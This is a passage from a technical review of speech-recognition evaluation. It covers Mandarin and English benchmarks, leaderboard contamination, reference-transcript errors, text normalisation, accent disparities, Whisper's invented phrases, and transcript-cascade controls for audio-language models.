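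The table also shows that progress on the benchmark only partly carried over to phone recordings. Between the weakest recogniser and the best, the CER fell by 4.6 percentage points on the microphone recordings but by only about 1.8 on the phone recordings. The first neural model greatly reduced the CER on the test set but barely reduced it on the iPhone recordings.

The 25.00% on THCHS30 needs a different explanation, and Bu and colleagues attribute it to the text. Their recognisers used a language model that predicts each word from the two before it, trained only on AISHELL-1's training transcripts, about 1.3 million words. THCHS30's sentences come from an unrelated domain. They argue that AISHELL-1 covers the sounds of Mandarin well and that an adapted language model "will fill the performance gap".

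This is plausible, since a recogniser can't output a word that is missing from its vocabulary, but the paper doesn't test an adapted language model. Better acoustic models lowered the CER on THCHS30 from 32.23% to 25.00%, so the text was not the only cause of errors. Unfamiliar voices and equipment may also have contributed. Current systems often contain a large language model trained on far more varied text, so this mismatch should affect them less.

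### Three devices in AISHELL-2

AISHELL-2 has 1,000 hours of training speech from 1,991 people, all recorded on iPhones. It is more varied than AISHELL-1. About a third of the speakers have southern accents, and about a third recorded in a living room with natural echo instead of a studio. The topics include voice commands and some free speaking. The test set is still narrow, with 5,000 utterances from 10 speakers, but it comes in iPhone, Android and high-fidelity microphone versions.

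Du and colleagues trained their baseline on the iPhone recordings alone. It had a CER of 8.81% on the iPhone version, 9.59% on Android and 10.87% on the microphone. The high-fidelity microphone gave the highest error rate here, although it had given the lowest for the best AISHELL-1 recogniser. Both baselines made more errors on recordings from devices other than the one used for their training data, whatever the device's quality.

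Training on larger and more varied collections has nearly closed this gap. *Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that an early audio-language model from Alibaba had an error rate of 3.1% on the iPhone version and 3.3% on each of the other two.

### Scores since 2017

Qwen-Audio had an error rate of 1.29% on AISHELL-1, about a sixth of the 2017 baseline's. Chu and colleagues call this a word error rate, but they almost certainly counted characters, as is normal for Mandarin.

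Several specialised recognisers have since achieved error rates below 1%. Alibaba's *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) lists 0.54% for FireRed-ASR, from the social media company Xiaohongshu. *FireRedASR2S* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.57% for a version of FireRed-ASR's successor, and *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.59% for a model from the carmaker NIO. The most recent figures are in Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), which also covers commercial rivals.

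| System | Published | AISHELL-1 CER |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline of Bu and colleagues | 2017 | 7.62% |
| Qwen-Audio | November 2023 | 1.29% |
| FireRed-ASR | 2025 | 0.54% |
| FireRedASR2-AED | March 2026 | 0.57% |
| NIO's model | April 2026 | 0.59% |
| Fun-ASR-Flash | September 2026 | 0.76% |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR | September 2026 | 1.03% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | September 2026 | 3.34% |

None of the 2026 systems beats FireRed-ASR, so the benchmark seems to have little room left to measure progress. Its rankings also differ from those of other tests. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR does worse than the company's Fun-ASR-Flash on AISHELL-1 but better on the Mandarin part of FLEURS, another public test, where its CER is 2.08% and Fun-ASR-Flash's is 5.52%.

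The Fun-ASR team warn that old public test sets may have leaked into training data, and they also tested systems on newer material. On AISHELL-1, FireRed-ASR had an error rate of 0.54%, less than half of Fun-ASR's 1.22%. Fun-ASR did better on the team's in-house recordings, with 6.66% against FireRed-ASR's 10.10%, and on speech with complex background noise, with 11.29% against 15.56%.

Alibaba built Fun-ASR and chose these tests, so one would expect the system to do well. But Seed-ASR, a rival system from ByteDance, also beat FireRed-ASR on both sets, with error rates of 7.20% and 12.90%, even though its public service had done worse than FireRed-ASR on AISHELL-1, at 1.63%. Alibaba's role therefore probably doesn't fully explain the reversal, which could come from leaked test data, or from FireRed-ASR being better suited to clean read speech.

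### Meetings and noise

WenetSpeech, a large Mandarin corpus, includes a test set of meetings. Xu and colleagues report that the FireRedASR2 version that scored 0.57% on AISHELL-1 has a CER of 4.53% on these meetings, about eight times as high. The other systems in their comparison scored between 4.3% and 5.9%. The *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese speech company iFlytek, lists scores between 5.5% and 6.4% for three models on the same test set, and 14.21% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

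Some of these errors may come from mistakes in the reference transcripts. The Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR team scored their model on WenetSpeech's internet recordings using corrected transcripts, because some of the originals did not match the audio.

Noise makes a larger difference. Even after training for noise, Fun-ASR had an error rate of 19.88% on recordings from canteens, compared with 6.24% on those from meetings. iFlytek's model and two of Alibaba's all had a CER between 37% and 41% on iFlytek's set of very noisy Mandarin.

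### Regional speech

Xie and colleagues scored seven models on the same tests, which avoids comparing figures from different papers. KeSpeech contains speech in Mandarin and its regional varieties. The Sichuanese column shows scores on the harder of two test sets. ASCEND contains spontaneous conversations that mix Chinese and English.

| Model | AISHELL-1 | KeSpeech | Sichuanese, hard | ASCEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
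| NIO's model | 0.59% | 4.56% | 21.93% | 11.79% |
| FireRedASR-LLM | 0.73% | 3.53% | 24.76% | 11.25% |
| Step-Audio2-mini | 0.81% | 3.98% | 25.35% | 13.50% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.92% | 6.00% | 25.16% | 18.68% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1.51% | 4.98% | 20.35% | 10.87% |
| Fun-ASR-nano | 1.81% | 7.18% | 23.76% | 11.91% |
| GLM-ASR-nano | 2.41% | 9.59% | 33.61% | 12.29% |

Every model gets at least a fifth of the characters wrong on the hard Sichuanese set, even though linguists class Sichuanese as a form of Mandarin. The weakest model on AISHELL-1 is also the weakest on regional speech, but AISHELL-1 scores are a poor predictor of which model does best there. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B ranks fifth on AISHELL-1 and first on both the hard Sichuanese set and ASCEND.

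Chinese "dialects" also include varieties that most Mandarin speakers can't follow, such as Cantonese and the speech of Wenzhou. Xu and colleagues' larger model has an average error rate of 11.55% on 19 public tests of dialects and accents, compared with 2.89% on four Mandarin tests.

Systems can differ widely on dialects. On an internal Alibaba test of 16 dialects, Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR has an average CER of 9.40%, ByteDance's Doubao-ASR 16.77% and a Tencent system 20.40%. For Wenzhou, Alibaba's model has a CER of 14.22% and both rivals almost 65%. However, for nine of the dialects, including Wenzhou's, the expected output is a translation into standard Mandarin instead of a transcript. A system that transcribed the dialect words faithfully would lose points, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in task.

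### Switching between Mandarin and English

Many Mandarin speakers use English words or phrases in conversation, which linguists call code-switching. Researchers score transcripts of this speech with a mixed error rate that counts characters for the Chinese and words for the English. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, the seven models have error rates between 10.87% and 18.68% on ASCEND. Qwen3-Omni, a general audio-language model, does worst, although it beat three specialised recognisers on AISHELL-1.

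One possible reason is that a general model may do something other than transcribe. *Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes a model that had little exposure to mixed speech and, when asked to transcribe it, often translated everything into one language or repeated itself. This may have happened with Qwen3-Omni too. Xie and colleagues counted outputs that were more than 50% longer than the reference and had no words in common with it. Qwen3-Omni produced these for 1.78% of the mixed recordings and 0.013% of the Mandarin ones.

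How a test is made matters as much here as it does for AISHELL-1. The Fun-ASR team generated mixed sentences with a language model, turned them into synthetic speech and added that speech to the training data. The error rate fell from 4.53% to 1.70% on a test set that was also synthetic, but only from 4.76% to 4.56% on in-house recordings.

Spontaneous speech can be harder still. SEAME is a corpus of conversations from Singapore and Malaysia. According to *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025), its speakers switch languages often, and either language can supply the grammar of a sentence. The starting model in *Progressive Refinement* (2026) had mixed error rates of 61.09% and 54.12% on SEAME's two test sets. The researchers lowered these rates by repeatedly training the model on its own transcripts of mixed-language speech.

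## The same recognisers on meetings, phone calls and unfamiliar accents

Recognisers that get one or two words in a hundred wrong on LibriSpeech get roughly five to ten wrong in meetings and customer calls, and more than ten with some accents. Some of these extra errors are mistakes in the reference transcripts. The increase varies so much between systems that a LibriSpeech score is a poor guide to which will do best elsewhere.

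### Two early comparisons

Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020), in *WER we are and WER we think we are*, tested three commercial recognisers on 50 customer-service calls. They wanted to challenge the belief that speech recognition was mostly solved, which error rates of 2 to 3% on standard datasets had encouraged. They also used two older public tests of American phone conversations. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, people mostly talk to relatives and friends.

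| System | Customer calls | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 11.62% | 17.69% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 11.45% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 10.2% | 15.85% |

The customer calls were much harder than Switchboard but barely harder than CallHome. The larger gap is between the commercial systems and the best research results of the time, about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome. Szymański's team offer two explanations. Researchers usually feed a recogniser one utterance at a time, with the boundaries marked, while the commercial systems received five-minute stretches and had to detect the speech themselves. Research systems also tend to use a language model fitted to the benchmark's own training transcripts.

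Both explanations concern how researchers run the tests, so the study is better evidence that published scores are optimistic than that real calls are harder than every benchmark. It doesn't include LibriSpeech scores for the three systems, and legal constraints kept the team from naming the systems or releasing the calls.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Whisper. They compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier Facebook recogniser, that had the same WER of 2.7% on test-clean. The wav2vec model was trained on LibriSpeech's training set, while Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio but not on that set.

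Wav2vec and Whisper were level on test-clean, but on 13 other test sets wav2vec's average WER was 29.3%, more than twice Whisper's 12.8%. On meetings recorded with headsets, the figures were 37.0% and 16.9%. The comparison slightly favours Whisper because this version of wav2vec had no language model to help it choose between similar-sounding words, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

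### The Open ASR Leaderboard

The *Open ASR Leaderboard*, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, is the most widely used public comparison of recognisers. On 27 March 2026 it covered 86 systems from 26 organisations and 12 datasets. Developers submit a script that runs their model, and the maintainers check it in their own environment before updating the ranking. This removes many of the differences in procedure that make scores from separate papers hard to compare.

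The leaderboard has three tracks. The short-form track uses English recordings of up to 30 seconds, the most Whisper can process at once. The long-form track uses longer English recordings, and the multilingual track covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Each track ranks systems by their average WER, with every dataset counting equally.

In March 2026 the short-form track had eight test sets, two of them from LibriSpeech, so audiobooks made up a quarter of the average. Cohere's Transcribe led at 5.42%. gmagazine breaks that score down by dataset. Orze gives a similar breakdown for Orze-ASR-3Way, a later system in which two recognisers vote on changes to the transcript of a third. Orze's scores use corrected references for AMI, Earnings22, GigaSpeech and VoxPopuli.

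| Test set | Material | Cohere Transcribe | Orze-ASR-3Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | Audiobooks | 1.25% | 1.02% |
| LibriSpeech test-other | Audiobooks | 2.37% | 2.41% |
| AMI | Meetings | about 8% | 6.93% |
| Earnings22 | Company earnings calls | about 11% | 5.24% |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | – | 6.68% |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | – | 2.78% |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | – | 1.58% |

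Both systems' WER is more than six times as high on AMI as on test-clean. Without the two LibriSpeech sets, Cohere's average would rise from 5.42% to about 6.6%. However, the Orze system does better on SPGISpeech than on test-other, so business speech isn't always harder than audiobooks. Much of the speech in financial presentations is prepared, whereas AMI is the only one of the eight sets that the leaderboard classes as purely spontaneous.

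A newer test also suggests that spontaneous speech is harder to recognise than scripted speech. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded people reading out realistic requests to voice assistants, then kept the recordings private so that developers couldn't train on them. According to its *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), the readers came from 17 accent groups and about 30% of the recordings had background noise. The best system, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, had a WER of only 1.6% on these recordings, compared with 4.1% on earnings calls with corrected references. New recordings, varied accents and some noise did not raise its WER far above typical LibriSpeech scores when people were reading from a script.

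### How much of the gap is in the references

Artificial Analysis also corrected the references for parts of VoxPopuli and Earnings22 by hand, which lowered the average WER of the models they tested by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22. They dropped a third set, AMI recorded with a distant microphone, from their benchmark because they found so many errors in its transcripts.

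Correcting the reference transcripts for the Earnings22 recordings lowered the WER of NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 by 7.4 points to 4.9%, so about 60% of the errors in its original score came from the references. Before the correction, the model's error rate on earnings calls seemed to be about eight times its 1.52% on test-clean. Afterwards it was about three times as high. The corrected Earnings22 set has only six recordings, totalling about two hours, so the ratio would probably change with other calls.

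Reference errors are therefore a much larger problem for spontaneous speech than for audiobooks. If they aren't corrected, a test of spontaneous speech will exaggerate how much worse a recogniser does on it than on read speech.

Corrections also make it hard to follow progress on the leaderboard. Codesota's *Word error rate, ranked* copied the short-form ranking on 22 May 2026, when IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B had the lowest average, at 5.33%. Edge0's *ARK-ASR-3B* later lists 5.04%, but that average leaves out TED-LIUM, a set of TED talks. Orze-ASR-3Way's 3.81% also leaves out TED-LIUM and uses the corrected references. The fall from 5.42% to 3.81% therefore reflects both better recognition and easier scoring. The error rate on test-clean, a test set that did not change, fell from 1.25% to 1.02%, which suggests a smaller improvement.

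### Short clips and whole recordings

The best long-form average in March 2026 was 7.32%, from Scribe v2. That is about two percentage points above the best short-form average, but the difference can't be attributed to recording length alone because the two tracks use different material. Only TED-LIUM and Earnings22 appear in both, and the short-form track uses only five of Earnings22's 119 hours. The long-form track has no audiobooks and adds Earnings21, another set of earnings calls, and CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers.

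The choice of test material can change an average more than any recent model has. The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models* covers an earlier edition of the ranking, in which RevAI's Fusion averaged 5.04% on long-form audio. In March 2026 it averaged 9.54%. The recogniser is unlikely to have become that much worse, so the test material probably became harder.

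The order of the systems is more informative than the difference between the averages.

| System | Short-form average | Long-form average |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% |
| RevAI Fusion | 7.12% | 9.54% |
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 10.7% |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 11.2% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% |

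NVIDIA's Canary Qwen is slightly ahead of Scribe v2 on short clips but almost four points behind it on long recordings, where it only ties the much older Whisper Large v3. The top three long-form systems in the table are closed commercial products. The leaderboard's maintainers suggest that the companies behind them may have tuned them for long recordings. Another possibility is that developers of open models have concentrated on the short-form ranking, which gets more attention.

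Most recognisers also need long recordings to be cut into segments first. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) measured how much the cutting matters. The speech company AppTek had pairs of people act out unscripted calls between customers and agents, about ten minutes long on average. Professional annotators transcribed the calls without automatic tools, and none of the material had previously been public. The researchers ran 12 open models on the same recordings, cut in different ways.

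| Model | Cut by hand | Cut by Silero, an automatic speech detector | Cut every 30 seconds | Cut every 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 7.9% | 8.3% | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| Parakeet v3 | 8.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 18.8% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 10.7% | 15.0% | 42.9% | – |

Whisper's WER on the same calls ranged from 10.7% to 42.9% depending only on where the audio was cut. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR was hardly affected and did best with the longest pieces. A test on hand-cut clips would show a difference of less than three percentage points between the two models, which could badly understate the gap on an uncut call.

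### What normalisation changes

Ranking recognisers together requires the same text normalisation for all of them, partly because some leave out "um" while others keep it. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* uses rules that closely follow Whisper's. They remove punctuation, casing and filler words, convert number words to digits, and standardise spelling.

Suppose the verbatim reference transcript of a caller's request is "Um, I I need eight grey chairs." Recogniser A outputs "I need 8 gray chairs" and recogniser B outputs "Um, I I need eight grey hairs."

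Without normalisation, the reference has seven words. A leaves out "Um," and one "I", and its "8", "gray" and "chairs" don't match the reference's "eight", "grey" and "chairs.", which includes the full stop. That makes five errors and a WER of 71%. B has one wrong word, for a WER of 14%, although a reader would much prefer A's transcript.

Normalisation turns the reference into "i i need 8 gray chairs", which has six words. A now has one error, the missing repetition, and B has one, the word "hairs", so both get a WER of 17%. Normalisation has removed four spurious errors from A's score, but a recogniser that tidied up a stammer still gets the same WER as one that misheard what the caller wanted.

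These rules can change scores by more than the gaps between leading systems. Beck and colleagues added rules for their own dataset to the leaderboard's, and the additions lowered every model's WER by about 0.8 to 1.1 points. In March 2026, the top six systems in the short-form ranking were within 0.34 points of each other. Artificial Analysis wrote further rules for cases such as "7:00pm" and "7pm", or a phone number with its digits grouped differently.

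Some of the differences that normalisation removes matter to users. "No, more tests are needed" and "No more tests are needed" mean opposite things, but a recogniser that confuses them still gets a perfect score because normalisation deletes the comma. Fillers can matter too, for example to a teacher who wants to assess a learner's fluency from a transcript. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites estimates that fillers make up 5 to 10% of spontaneous speech, and that people speaking a second language use them at more than twice the rate of native speakers. It also cites a study in which Whisper transcribed only 56% of disfluent words correctly, a weakness that the score largely hides when the scoring program deletes fillers.

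The leaderboard's rules don't remove repetitions, so the effect of repetitions on the score depends on the dataset. AMI's references keep them, while LibriSpeech's contain no disfluencies. A recogniser that always writes repetitions such as "I I need" will match references that keep them and lose points against references that leave them out, even if it transcribes every spoken word correctly.

### Recognisers fitted to several tests

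The *Open ASR Leaderboard* compares each model's results across datasets. To guard against contamination, it also includes in each track at least one dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on it.

The comparison across datasets works less well if many developers have fitted their models to the same public tests. In the study by Lebryk and colleagues, the six models with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) were also the six that most often reproduced mistakes in its references, so none of them would look anomalous beside the others. They reproduced 18 to 30% of the mistakes, while every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

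A rough calculation suggests this behaviour matters on VoxPopuli. The mistakes affect about 3% of the reference words. A model that reproduces 25% of them instead of 5% would score about 0.6 percentage points better, close to the 0.7-point gap between the sixth-best model and those at 6.5% or above. Averaged over eight datasets, the gain would be less than 0.1 points, but Cohere led the March ranking by only 0.05.

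*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, discusses an example that is hard to explain in any other way. A member of the European Parliament says that a committee voted on more than "one thousand six hundred" amendments, but the reference transcript has "more than 1 amendments". Four of the 11 models also wrote "1" or "one". This is wrong and ungrammatical, but a scoring program would count it as correct.

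The leaderboard's maintainers responded by adding private tests. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes 11 new English sets from two data companies, covering scripted and conversational speech in American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents. The leaderboard shows averages for scripted, conversational, American and non-American speech, but not scores for individual sets, so that developers can't tune their models to one supplier's data or one accent. A new tab shows how closely each model appears to be fitted to the public tests.

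The private sets do not count towards the default ranking. The two companies that supplied them also sell training data. Hugging Face asked them not to sell these recordings, but a developer who buys similar ones from the same supplier could still have an advantage. Excluding the private sets from the main average limits that risk, but the figure most people quote still comes entirely from public tests.

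### Accents and groups of speakers

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was as large on identical phrases spoken by both groups, which suggests that the systems had trouble with the speakers' pronunciation and not just with unfamiliar words or grammar.

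The AppTek calls allow a similar comparison with newer models and 14 varieties of English. Beck's team used the automatic speech detector to cut the calls for this test. The table shows nine of the varieties, with the average score of all 12 models beside the best model's score.

| Accent | Average of 12 models | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
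| Southern American | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| African American Vernacular | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Chinese | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

The models made about 42% more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of General American. Qwen3-ASR, the most accurate model, had a lower WER for both groups, but the relative gap was still 44%. Across all 14 accents, every model's WER was at least 2.2 times as high on its worst accent as on its best. More accurate models had smaller gaps in percentage points, but the ratio improved much less.

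These figures don't isolate the effect of accent, because each group has only 10 to 16 speakers and the groups differ in age, gender, equipment and the subjects they chose. A few clear speakers or good microphones could explain the good scores for Australian English, since it would be surprising if recognisers generally transcribed it more accurately than General American. The high error rates for Singaporean, Chinese and Scottish speakers are harder to dismiss because they hold for nearly all the models, but with ten or so speakers in each group, the exact size of each gap is uncertain.

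*Beyond WER* cites a study by Graham and Roll that found persistent gaps in WER for non-native accents. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) describes the gaps between standard and minority varieties of English as enduring. It orders recognisers by release date and uses mainstream American English as a control within each dataset. The control is useful because a fall in the error rate for one accent may only reflect a general improvement in recognition.

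Parakeet v3's scores suggest how accent and spontaneity combine. Its WER is 1.52% on test-clean, 5.5% on AppTek calls by General American speakers and 12.9% on calls by speakers with Chinese accents. The error rate more than triples from test-clean to unscripted calls, even for the variety that American developers are most likely to have trained on, and then more than doubles for speakers with Chinese accents.

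An average WER can hide such differences because it depends on how much each group speaks in the test set. If speakers of General American contribute 90% of the words and Singaporean speakers 10%, the averages in the table give a total of 0.9 × 7.1 + 0.1 × 14.8, or about 7.9%. If a new model lowered the first group's WER to 6.1% but raised the second group's to 20%, the total would fall to about 7.5%, and the model would move up a ranking despite being much worse for Singaporean speakers.

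### Words that nobody said

Recognisers sometimes write whole phrases that have no basis in the recording. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this using recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts that Whisper produced in 2023. They judged 38% of these inventions to be harmful in some way, for example by adding violence or making false claims about people.

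Whisper invented text more often when a larger share of the recording contained no speech. People with aphasia often pause for longer, so they were more exposed to the problem. Whisper generates text one token at a time, as a language model does, and can produce a fluent continuation even when the audio provides little evidence for it.

Invented sentences like these barely affect a WER. Suppose a test set has 1,000 clips of 20 words each, and a recogniser adds an invented ten-word sentence to ten of them. That makes 100 insertions against 20,000 reference words, which raises the WER by half a percentage point. Writing "a" for "the" 100 times would raise it by the same amount, although a doctor reading the transcripts would have far more reason to worry about the invented sentences.

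Many tests also leave out long silences, where recognisers are most likely to invent text, because dataset makers usually cut recordings into clips around the speech. WER is undefined for a clip with no speech, because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference, which is zero. Testing for invented text in silence needs a different measure, such as the share of silent clips for which a model outputs any text.

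Lebryk and colleagues found a worse problem for WER when they silenced spoken numbers. On LibriSpeech, some of the best models still wrote the exact number from the reference in 30 to 40% of cases. Some of the numbers could be guessed from the rest of the sentence, but several models got them right less often on new recordings by other audiobook readers. For four models, the surrounding audio made the missing number more probable when the voice came from the benchmark, but this effect almost vanished when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentence.

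A scoring program would count those numbers as correct because they match the reference. If a recogniser left gaps instead, as a careful human transcriber would, the program would count each gap as a deletion. In ordinary use there is no reference, and a recogniser that fills a gap in a bad phone line with a plausible number could put the wrong amount or dose into the record.

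## Tone, speaker and emphasis: what a transcript leaves out

A recogniser with a WER of 0% would write "great, another meeting" whether the speaker was delighted or sarcastic, a child or an adult, in a quiet room or next to a fire alarm. This limit comes from the task, so better recognition or corrected references can't remove it. A model could get a perfect score on LibriSpeech or AISHELL using only the words in the recordings.

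### One sentence, six readings

Speakers often change the meaning of a sentence by stressing a different word. "I didn't say she stole the money" has at least six readings:

| Stressed word | What the speaker implies |
|---|---|
| I | Someone else said it |
| didn't | The accusation that I said it is false |
| say | I may have hinted at it |
| she | Another person stole it |
| stole | She got the money some other way |
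| money | She stole something else |

All six readings have the same transcript, so a model that writes it correctly gets full marks even if it can't tell them apart. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) uses this sentence to introduce a benchmark of such cases. Annotators wrote sentences that have at least two meanings depending on the stress, and an actor recorded each one in at least two ways. The model gets a recording and chooses between two interpretations, so chance is 50%. A text-only model given a plain transcript can't do much better, because its input is the same for every recording of a sentence.

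People chose correctly 92.6% of the time on a sample of 100 recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best existing model at 77.5%, followed by GPT-4o's audio version at 68.8% and Qwen3-Omni at 64.6%. The other five scored between 49.5% and 56.8%.

The researchers then trained one of those five, Qwen2-Audio, on about 17,000 synthetic clips with marked stress. Its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 86.2%, while its WER on LibriSpeech's test-clean barely changed, from 2.31% to 2.29%. The test-clean scores therefore don't show that the trained version can interpret stress and the original mostly can't.

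The audiobook recordings in LibriSpeech contain emphasis that the transcripts leave out. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, studied a corpus derived from these recordings, in which software had given each word one of three levels of emphasis based on pitch, loudness and duration. The best model that used only the text predicted 68.8% of the labels correctly, not far above the 62.0% from always giving a word its most common label. A classifier fitted to the output of Whisper's audio encoder got 84.7%. When two people read the same text, the labels for their readings matched on only 63.8% of the words, so much of the emphasis depends on the reader.

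Whisper was trained to transcribe, but its encoder retains a good deal of information about emphasis that the transcript leaves out. An audio-language model with a similar encoder may still not use that information. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked Qwen2-Audio directly for the emphasis labels, it got 39.2% right with the recording and 43.1% with the text alone, both below the 48.0% it would have scored by always answering "not emphasised".

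### The transcript cascade as a control

A transcript cascade passes only the words to its language model, so researchers can use it as a control when they test an audio-language model. If the cascade scores as well on the same test, the words are enough to reach that score, and the score is no evidence that the audio-language model used anything else in the sound.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expresses the idea in terms of information. With A as the recording, T as its transcript and Y as the right answer, the "acoustic surplus" of a task is:

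ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

I(A; Y) is the mutual information between the recording and the answer, which measures how much the recording reduces uncertainty about the answer. The surplus is the information about the answer that the recording provides beyond the transcript. It can't be negative, because the recogniser makes the transcript from the recording. If a sentence has two equally likely readings and the stress settles which is right, the recording provides one bit about the answer and the transcript none, so the surplus is one bit. For a question about the topic of a news report, the surplus should be close to zero.

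In practice, researchers compare accuracies, which are harder to interpret. A cascade and an audio-language model usually contain different language models, so one may score higher because its language model is better at reasoning. To avoid this, Billa also built a cascade for each of three open audio-language models, combining Whisper with the same language model that the audio-language model uses. Equal scores are also ambiguous, because the test may be answerable from the transcript alone, or the audio-language model may be failing to use sound that would have helped.

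The table compares a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the best of the three open models on each test. The first three tests use synthetic speech, and the last two use dialogue from television shows.

| Test | Cascade | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 85.0% | 83.6% | 83.3% |
| Positive or negative opinion (SST-2) | 88.5% | 89.7% | 85.3% |
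| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 79.3% | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Emotion (MELD) | 51.8% | 51.9% | 43.6% |
| Sarcasm (MUStARD) | 60.0% | 68.1% | 61.0% |

Sarcasm is the only task on which an audio-language model clearly beats the cascade. The eight-point gap on 690 clips is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But Gemini's language model may be better than the cascade's at spotting sarcasm in the wording, and nobody outside Google can build a cascade with the same language model to check. The tie on MELD suggests that Gemini gained little from tone, though tone may still matter to emotion in a sitcom.

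When the open model Ultravox and its matched cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so the language model's reasoning was at fault. On topics, Ultravox works almost exactly like a cascade. On emotion, the two systems gave the same wrong answer 68% of the time, so the voice may have had more effect there.

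### Tests that the words mostly answer

*ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) ran the control on a Spanish benchmark of 1,000 questions, most of them multiple-choice. The recordings come from YouTube and last from a few seconds to over 80 minutes. Some speakers slur their speech because of a stroke or the nerve disease ALS.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 23.05% |
| Qwen3-4B, without the recording | 41.0% |
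| Whisper's transcript and Qwen3-4B | 60.0% |
| Five audio-language models | 49.2–52.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 74.4% |
| Trained linguist | 90.1% |

The transcript raised Qwen3-4B's score by 19 points, enough to beat every audio-language model except one. This is less surprising given that about half the questions involve recognising words or phrases. More surprisingly, the cascade got 63.9% on the multiple-choice questions about impaired speech, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36.7%. The comparison is imperfect because a size limit forced the researchers to leave the longest recordings out of Gemini's test.

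López and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Omni's 14-point lead over the cascade reflects the part of the benchmark that requires acoustic reasoning, but their results don't establish this. Qwen3-Omni has 30 billion parameters and the cascade's language model has 4 billion, so Qwen3-Omni may just make better use of the same words. To find out, one would have to test it on the transcripts alone.

Nguyen, Surapaneni and colleagues (2025), in *AU-Harness*, did this on other tests, giving a version of Qwen3-Omni the same tasks in writing, as speech, and as Whisper's transcript of the speech. Because the model was the same each time, differences in reasoning ability can't explain the results.

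| Test | Written original | Speech | Whisper's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.3% | 46.4% | 77.8% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 97.5% | 92.3% | 97.4% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 100) | 89.9 | 82.6 | 88.4 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 87.6% | 80.4% | 79.7% |

The voice adds nothing useful to an arithmetic problem, so speech should at best do as well as text. The model scored 31 points lower with speech than with text, and replacing the speech with a transcript made up the whole difference. The exception is IFEval, where the transcript did no better than the speech, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the task's sensitivity to small transcription errors.

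Many tests of reasoning over speech are of this type. Benchmark makers often convert written questions to synthetic speech, as Yang and colleagues describe in their survey. A high score shows that a model can recover the words and reason about them, which a good recogniser and a text-only model can do together.

The cascades in the AU-Harness comparison did badly when the answer was not in the spoken words. On a noise-detection test, two of them scored 49% and 47%, while the audio-language model Kimi-Audio scored 96%.

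### Who is speaking, and what else is audible

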